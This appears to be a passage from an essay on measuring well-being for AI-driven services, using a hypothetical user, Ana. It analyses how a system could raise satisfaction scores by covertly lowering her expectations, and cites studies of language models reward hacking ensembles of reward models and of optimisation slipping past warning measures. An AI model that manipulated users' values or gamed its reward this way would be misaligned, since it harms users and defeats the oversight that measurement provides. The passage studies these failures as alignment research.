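Fletcher and Reichlin each defend an objective list of six goods, but only achievement and friendship are on both. Reichlin's other four are knowledge, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. He leaves out virtue because good people are often unhappy, and doubts that pleasure belongs because it seldom lasts. Fletcher suspects that knowledge benefits people only when it is an achievement or an exercise of virtue, in which case listing it separately would count it twice.

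Fletcher would settle such questions by imagining two people whose lives are the same except that one has more of a certain good, and asking whether that person is better off. Reichlin asks whether most people want the good, get lasting satisfaction from it, can come to see its value and miss it when they lose it. A very large service might influence the results of Reichlin's test, since it can change what most people want. But his requirement of lasting satisfaction would probably still keep an addictive feed off the list.

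Some approaches need a list of fundamental capabilities, which Heitzig and Potham consider a drawback because such a list is hard to compile. They count every possible goal instead, but designers still have to decide which goals are separate, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient choice could make a system look more helpful than it is. A company that wrote its own list would have a similar temptation. If its service teaches vocabulary easily but does little for friendship, it could weight vocabulary heavily and friendship lightly, which would raise the score without changing the service or its users.

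## Do several goods resist better than one?

A list like Reichlin's differs from a satisfaction score in two ways. Its goods count regardless of what a person thinks of them, and there are six of them. Only the first difference protected Ana when the target was her circumstances, $c$, because $c$ is a single number. Her case therefore doesn't show whether several goods give more protection than one.

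### Four kinds of target

Lin (2015) argues in *Monism and pluralism* that the dispute over whether there is one good or several is about why things are good for someone. A monist thinks that whenever two things are good for someone in themselves, they are good for the same reason. A desire theorist can be a monist even if Ana wants a thousand different things, since all of them are good for her because she wants them. A pluralist thinks the reasons differ. Each view is compatible with the goods depending on her attitudes or not, which gives four possible positions.

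| | One good | Several goods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective | Overall satisfaction with life | Satisfaction with work, home and friends, rated separately |
| Objective | Years lived in good health | Health, knowledge and friendship |

*The Subjective List Theory of Well-Being* (2016) defends a theory with several basic goods, each of which involves the person's favourable attitudes, and argues that philosophers have neglected theories of this kind. Fletcher calls his list of goods objective, but it is close to a subjective list because he chose goods that nobody can have while remaining indifferent to them.

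### Many measures, one change

Suppose the operator asks Ana to rate her work, her home and her social life separately, and she holds all three to the same standard, $e$:

$$S_i = 5 + c_i - e.$$

If the system lowers $e$ by one point, all three ratings rise by one point, as do their average and their minimum. The operator might take this agreement as confirmation that Ana's life has improved. Ten more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, but a single objective measure, such as her pay, would help because it would not change. If Ana had a separate standard for each part of her life, the system would have to lower all three. That would take 3 units of effort, still far less than the 30 needed to improve all three parts of her life by a point.

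AI developers have run into a similar problem with reward models, which predict how people would judge a reply. A language model trained against one can learn to exploit its mistakes, so developers sometimes combine the scores of several. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were about equally accurate on familiar data, but disagreed more and more about the output of a language model trained to score well on one of them. Combining five reward models worked better than using one, especially if the five had been trained separately from the start. But the language models still exploited mistakes that all the reward models shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality.

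More recent work has found the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), averaging the judgments of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't stop the exploitation, because the trained model found tricks that worked on all four. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that combining reward models removes their independent errors but not the ones they share.

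Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much extra judges are worth. If $J$ judges are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, then averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal an error that all of them share. Detecting it takes further assumptions or an outside source of information about quality.

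These studies are about judging text and don't show how people's satisfaction behaves, but the statistical point still applies. If satisfaction is meant to indicate how good Ana's circumstances are, a fall in her general standards is an error shared by every satisfaction question, so the outside source has to be something her standards don't affect.

### Adding satisfaction to circumstances

An operator may still want to include satisfaction, if only because a life that leaves someone cold seems to lack something. The simplest way is a weighted sum of satisfaction and circumstances:

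$$wS + (1-w)c.$$

Since $S = 5 + c - e$, raising $c$ by one point raises both parts of the score, and so the whole score, by one point. That takes 10 units of effort, so the system gains 0.1 points per unit. Lowering $e$ by one point raises only $S$, so the system gains $w$ points for 1 unit of effort. The system therefore lowers Ana's expectations first whenever $w$ is greater than 0.1. With equal weights, lowering expectations gains five times as much per unit of effort as improving circumstances.

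An operator could set $w$ at 0.05, but would have to know that this was below the threshold. The threshold is the effort needed to lower expectations divided by the effort needed to improve circumstances, and nobody has measured either. It also falls as the system gets better at persuasion. If the system became more than twice as good, it would start lowering expectations even at 0.05.

Other ways of combining the two give less credit for a high score on only one. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), a benchmark that rates AI models' answers on several dimensions of a good life, uses the geometric mean so that strength in one area can't hide weakness in another. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. A stricter rule counts only the lower score.

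| What the system does | Effort | $S$ | $c$ | Equal-weight sum | Geometric mean | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Lowers $e$ by 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lowers $e$ by 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Raises $c$ by 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Lowers $e$ by 1 and raises $c$ by 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The geometric mean hardly helps Ana. It would severely penalise a satisfaction score near zero, but hers only has to be somewhat out of line with her circumstances, and lowering her expectations takes so little effort that it remains the better choice.

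The minimum rule resists much better. Lowering $e$ helps only until $S$ reaches 4. From then on $e$ is 5, so $S$ equals $c$, and only better circumstances can raise the score. Reaching a score of 7 takes 31 units of effort, 30 of them spent on Ana's circumstances. When satisfaction was the only target, the same score took 4 units, all spent on her expectations.

But the rule has serious drawbacks. It protects Ana only once her satisfaction has risen to match her circumstances. Suppose she had a very good job ($c = 8$) and very high expectations ($e = 10$). Her satisfaction would be 3, and the system would lower her expectations by five points before it did anything else.

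The system's reward under this rule also depends only on the lowest score. If an incurable illness keeps someone's health at 2 while her friendships and knowledge stand at 6, the system earns the same reward whether it helps her make friends or lets her friendships fall to 2 through neglect.

The rule also assumes that a 4 for satisfaction means as much as a 4 for circumstances. If the operator had chosen a satisfaction scale on which every score was three points lower, the system would have lowered Ana's expectations by four points instead of one. Eisenstein and colleagues faced the same problem, because the scores of reward models trained on comparisons can differ by an arbitrary constant, which makes their minimum meaningless. They changed the training to make the scores comparable, but the minimum still did worse than the average, the median, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

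Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to any single total, because people may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. They suggest representing values as several separate objectives, so that some outcomes rank neither above nor below others. That would better reflect how people think, but it doesn't by itself protect Ana. If the operator accepts any change that improves one measure and worsens none, it can lower her expectations, because $S$ rises and $c$ stays the same. Requiring every measure to rise would prevent this, but it would also rule out a new friendship that did nothing for her health.

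Adding goods to an objective list weakens some of the remaining incentives to change Ana. When a better job in another city was worth 2 points, the system gained by weakening her attachment to her father. Suppose the list also includes family relationships, and hers would fall by 3 points. The total would then fall by 1, so the system would no longer gain by doing this. If the loss counted for only 1 point, the system would still gain 1. A longer list makes it harder to sacrifice one part of a person's life for another, provided that both parts are on the list and the weights are about right.

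### When satisfaction rises alone

Several measures can be useful even if nobody combines them. In Ana's case,

$$S - c = 5 - e,$$

so the gap between her satisfaction and her circumstances depends only on her expectations. It starts at −1. If the system lowers her expectations by four points, the gap becomes 3, and the change of four points shows exactly what happened. Real lives don't follow a formula, but an operator can still watch for satisfaction that rises while health, friendships and knowledge stay flat.

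Such a pattern is a reason to investigate, but it can have innocent explanations. Users may have gained something that isn't on the list, such as the pleasure of playing the guitar without playing it well. They may be giving more generous ratings, or coming to terms with an injury. Health can also take years to respond to a change that people enjoy immediately. Comparing users with a randomly chosen group who don't use the service would help rule out some of these explanations, because ordinary ageing and good news affect both groups.

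Measures of different goods have already diverged in experiments with AI assistants. Warmer versions, for example, increased people's attachment without improving their emotional health. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found another divergence in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 2,939 people write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI help, and 11,091 others guess what the writers were like. With AI help, writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them, so a company that measured only their approval would have missed the problem. When the team trained reward models to reduce the distortions, users found the resulting text less acceptable, so a company that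 did the same would have had to give up some approval.

A warning measure is useful only while nothing optimises against it. Stray and colleagues describe three ways in which companies use a new measure of content: they add it to the training objective, favour product changes that improve it, or adjust the ranking of items directly. The second is also optimisation, though it resembles monitoring, because it selects among versions of a system much as population-based training does. If a company tries fifty versions and releases those that raise satisfaction without triggering a warning, it will tend to pick any that raise satisfaction in ways the measure misses. The company can reduce this risk by keeping some measures out of release decisions and using them only for occasional audits.

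### Putting autonomy on the list

Manipulation can leave a person's health, friendships and knowledge intact, but it directly reduces their autonomy. Suppose the score is $S + c + A$, where $A$ is Ana's autonomy, and that $A$ falls by $a$ points for each point by which the system covertly lowers her expectations. Lowering them then adds $1 - a$ points to the score per unit of effort. Improving her circumstances raises both $S$ and $c$, adding 2 points for 10 units of effort, or 0.2 per unit. The system therefore leaves her expectations alone if $a$ is greater than 0.8.

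This works only if the measure of autonomy reflects the loss. If $A$ is just how free Ana says she feels, $A$ may even rise, because someone who wants less runs into fewer obstacles. Adding autonomy to the target would then reward the manipulation twice.

*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people interact with computers, distinguishes material autonomy, which is having real authority over one's decisions and the practical means to exercise it, from perceived autonomy, which is feeling free. The review reports that researchers worry AI systems can manipulate perceived autonomy. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), earlier experiments found that biased writing assistants changed both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards, often without their noticing.

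The standard psychological scales measure the feeling of autonomy. *Digital Educational Support Groups Administered through WhatsApp Messenger Improve Health-Related Knowledge* used one of them, the Index of Autonomous Functioning, with new adolescent mothers in the Dominican Republic. Its 15 statements cover how much a person endorses her own actions, takes an interest in her own experience and gives in to pressure. According to *With or Without You?*, the Basic Psychological Needs Scales include a statement that one feels free to choose one's own way of life. Ana could sincerely agree with that statement once she has come to endorse her lower standards.

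There is some evidence of this outside invented examples. Gram, Morrison and colleagues (2016), in *Validating an Agency-based Tool for Measuring Women's Empowerment*, tested the Relative Autonomy Index in rural Nepal. The index is based on people's answers about how far they act for their own reasons and how far because of outside pressure. Women who scored high on one tended to score high on the other (a correlation of 0.64), although one would expect the opposite. Both scores were also higher among women with less education and less say over large purchases. Gram and colleagues conclude that a high score for acting on one's own reasons may reflect "internalized oppression". Some women may also have agreed with every statement, since interviews showed that respondents had trouble with the four-point answer scale. Either way, a programme paid according to these answers could have earned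 more where women had less power.

### Checking her answers against the facts

The most careful attempt to avoid this problem in a general survey is British. *Measuring Inequality* (Burchardt, Evans and Holder, 2010) divides autonomy into three components: reflecting on one's own situation, making decisions or freely delegating them, and having a wide range of good options. It calls the main obstacle to the first component "conditioned expectations", which is close to what the system does to Ana. The report also criticises an existing measure of hope in old age because it gives a better score to people who respond to a disabling illness by lowering their aspirations.

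They tested their questions on 1,071 people and compared what people felt with more factual answers, such as whose views count in a decision. On major household expenses, 14.8% of the sample may have lacked the ability to reflect on their situation, 8.4% an active part in decisions, and 32.1% a good range of options. One sign of conditioned expectations is that someone calls her situation unsuitable but doesn't want to improve it. The test gives an odd result for Ana's job, assuming she makes her own decisions and is confident enough.

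| Stage | Is her job suitable? | Does she want to improve things? | Sign of conditioned expectations? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the system acts | No | Yes | No |
| Partway through | No | No | Yes |
| Afterwards | Yes | No | No |

The test detects her case only while she is still giving up. Burchardt and colleagues call identifying conditioned expectations a methodological challenge, and found self-reflection particularly hard to capture in survey questions.

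Researchers can also look at the person's surroundings. *Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy Urban Middle Class Women in Delhi* compares an adapted Relative Autonomy Index with a separate measure of family, friends and the use of resources. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, observes that measures used in development work tend to cover control over decisions but not effective freedom, and that they tend to cover goals people have reason to value rather than goals they actually value. Both are gaps for most purposes, but the second helps protect against tampering, because a system can change what Ana values more easily than what she has reason to value.

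### Judging the assistant instead

Another approach is to score the system's conduct, which doesn't require the user's testimony. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) sent 25 AI models 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, including correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating her values. Another model graded the replies. Average scores for the six behaviours ranged from 24% to 42%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25%. The grading model agreed with the average rating from a panel of 468 people better than individual panel members agreed with the rest.

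The test of value manipulation is narrow, however. The simulated user announces an odd priority, such as a love of palindromes, and the model loses points if it steers her towards money or some other conventional benefit. Each test is a single exchange, so it can't detect a gradual change like Ana's. Sturgeon and colleagues also say developers shouldn't use the scores as optimisation targets.

Sharma and colleagues instead graded real conversations with Claude by their disempowerment potential, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only when the human answered "severe".

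A transcript seldom shows what someone's own values are, so the team relied on signs such as regret. In its main sample, it found no users whose value judgements had clearly been distorted. Such cases may be very rare, but the method would also miss a user whose values had changed thoroughly, because she would have nothing to regret.

Counting Ana's options avoids relying on her testimony or her regrets, but Heitzig and Potham need a model of how a person would behave if she pursued each possible goal. If that model overestimates her abilities, the measure will be too high. Kanwal and Tran argue that outside options aren't enough, because a system can also narrow a person's ability to form and revise her own judgements. For example, Ana may still be able to get a better job but never think of trying.

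An operator could look for that loss without asking people how free they feel. It would record people's goals before they use the assistant, randomly assign some to go without it for a year, and then count the goals each group had abandoned. If 30% of users had given up looking for a better job, compared with 10% of the others, the assistant very probably caused the difference. Someone would still have to read the conversations to find out whether it had discouraged users or given them honest advice about the job market.
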